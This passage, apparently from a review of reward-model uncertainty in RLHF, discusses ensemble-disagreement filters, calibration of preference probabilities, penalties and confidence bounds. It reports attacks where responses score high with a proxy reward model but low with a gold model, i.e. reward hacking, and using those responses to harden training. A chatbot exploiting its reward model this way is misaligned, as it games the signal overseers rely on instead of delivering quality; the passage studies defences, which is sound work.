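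With the filter, 93% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 73% without it. An attack succeeded if the first model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it far below. Some of this gain is automatic, because the filter requires an above-average score from the first model. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

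They doubt that penalising disagreement throughout training is a good idea, because disagreement was almost unrelated to the gold score among ordinary responses. A penalty would add noise to the ranking of those responses, whereas a filter with a high cut-off would not affect most of them.

### What each use requires

A developer who wants to forecast labels needs calibrated preference probabilities and can ignore the spread. If the forecast is for a newly trained chatbot, the probabilities must be calibrated on that chatbot's responses.

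A miscalibrated spread can still be used to filter responses if it ranks them correctly by risk. Spreads of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 lead to the same decisions as spreads of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 because the order is the same. Menet and colleagues proved that even a correct variance is only moderately correlated with the squared error, so the ranking will never be perfect for individual errors. Developers should therefore judge a filter by how many bad responses it removes and how many good ones it loses.

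A penalty with a tuned coefficient weighs spread against reward, so the spread must do more than rank responses in the right order. Any error in its size must be by about the same factor on every kind of response. The size itself must be right if theory fixes the coefficient, as in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, or if the rule subtracts one variance from another, as UARM does.

Confidence bounds also need a correctly scaled spread. Suppose a developer releases a response only if the mean preference probability minus two standard deviations is above 0.5. With a mean of 0.7 and a reported standard deviation of 0.08, the lower bound is 0.54 and the response passes. If the ensemble's typical error is 0.2, the bound should be 0.30 and the response should fail. Paired labels on similar responses would reveal that the reported standard deviation is too small and provide the factor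 of 2.5 needed to correct it.
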